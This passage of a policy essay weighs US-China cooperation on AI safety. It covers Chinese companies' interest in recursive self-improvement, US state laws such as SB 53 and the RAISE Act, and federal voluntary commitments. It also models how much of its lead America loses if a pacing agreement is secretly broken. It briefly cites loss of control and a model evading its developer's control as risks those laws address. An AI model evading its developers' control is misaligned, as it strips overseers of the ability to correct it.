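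Chinese companies' actions suggest that they still put speed first. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", and Zhipu has made it a goal. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. If so, their leaders could support safety tests in good faith and see no reason for a pause. Americans would learn far more from a binding Chinese rule requiring human approval before an AI system trained its successor than from another article.

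### How far Washington does

State legislatures have imposed more binding rules on American AI developers than Congress has. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It covers risks that include a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

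These laws burden the leading American companies without requiring anything from Beijing in return. Legislators passed them after years of lobbying about the danger of falling behind China, which suggests that the legislators believed in the risks the laws address. The burden is fairly light, though, because the laws require plans, reports and audits but set no limit on how capable a model may be. U.S. states also do not conduct foreign policy, so a Chinese official will care more about what Washington does.

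The federal government prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the White House secured a safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The same day, Trump gave regulators 60 days to define "super intelligence", in an attempt to bring scattered state rules under federal oversight. A reader in Beijing might suspect that Washington wanted to replace binding state laws with promises, although a federal law could be stricter.

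Fear of hacking led federal officials to issue the June order against Anthropic's models, which was binding and cost an American company sales. The administration has shown less sign of fearing a loss of control over AI, which Kratsios had called an "ideological fixation" a year before the order. Trump's language has since shifted. In November he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs records. Neither government has yet made a binding national rule about loss of control, the danger that worries Amodei and Zeng most, so each government has a fair reason to doubt the other.

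### The cost of each mistake

A government that rejects a sincere proposal loses whatever safety it would have gained. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that guardrails cannot win worldwide acceptance without the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and that American attempts to contain China had blocked progress towards them. Like Bauschard, it warns that a country may attack first if it thinks its rival is about to win the race. It adds that such an attack could be a mistake, because nobody will be sure how close the rival is. The essay also cites Amodei's own warning in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

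Accepting a proposal that serves only its author can also do harm. Dodge and Hochberg point to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff later ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that Western control of key AI inputs could last another five to ten years. If Washington gave up that control in return for promises, it could not take back the chips it had already sold.

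How much a safety proposal weakens a country's competitive position depends heavily on what it requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the effect of safety rules on the American lead as "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That may be true of testing and reporting, but it is not true of selling advanced chips or of a long slowdown that only one side observes.

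How much of its lead the United States would lose if China broke a pacing agreement depends on how soon inspectors noticed. If American companies slow to a fraction *s* of full speed while Chinese companies secretly continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by (1 − *s*) × *T*, where *T* is the time before anyone finds out. At half speed, the United States would lose six weeks of its lead if inspectors caught the cheating after three months, and six months if they needed a year. If it started with an eight-month lead, it would still be about six and a half months ahead in the first case, but only two months ahead in the second. Verification that detects cheating sooner therefore makes it safer to accept an offer from a rival whose motives remain unclear.

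Officials also have personal reasons to fear signing a bad agreement more than refusing a good one. If a minister signs a bad agreement, the rival's gains may become visible within a year or two, and her opponents will know she is responsible. If she refuses a good one, nobody can point to the accident it would have prevented unless that accident happens, and even then she can say that the rival would have cheated.
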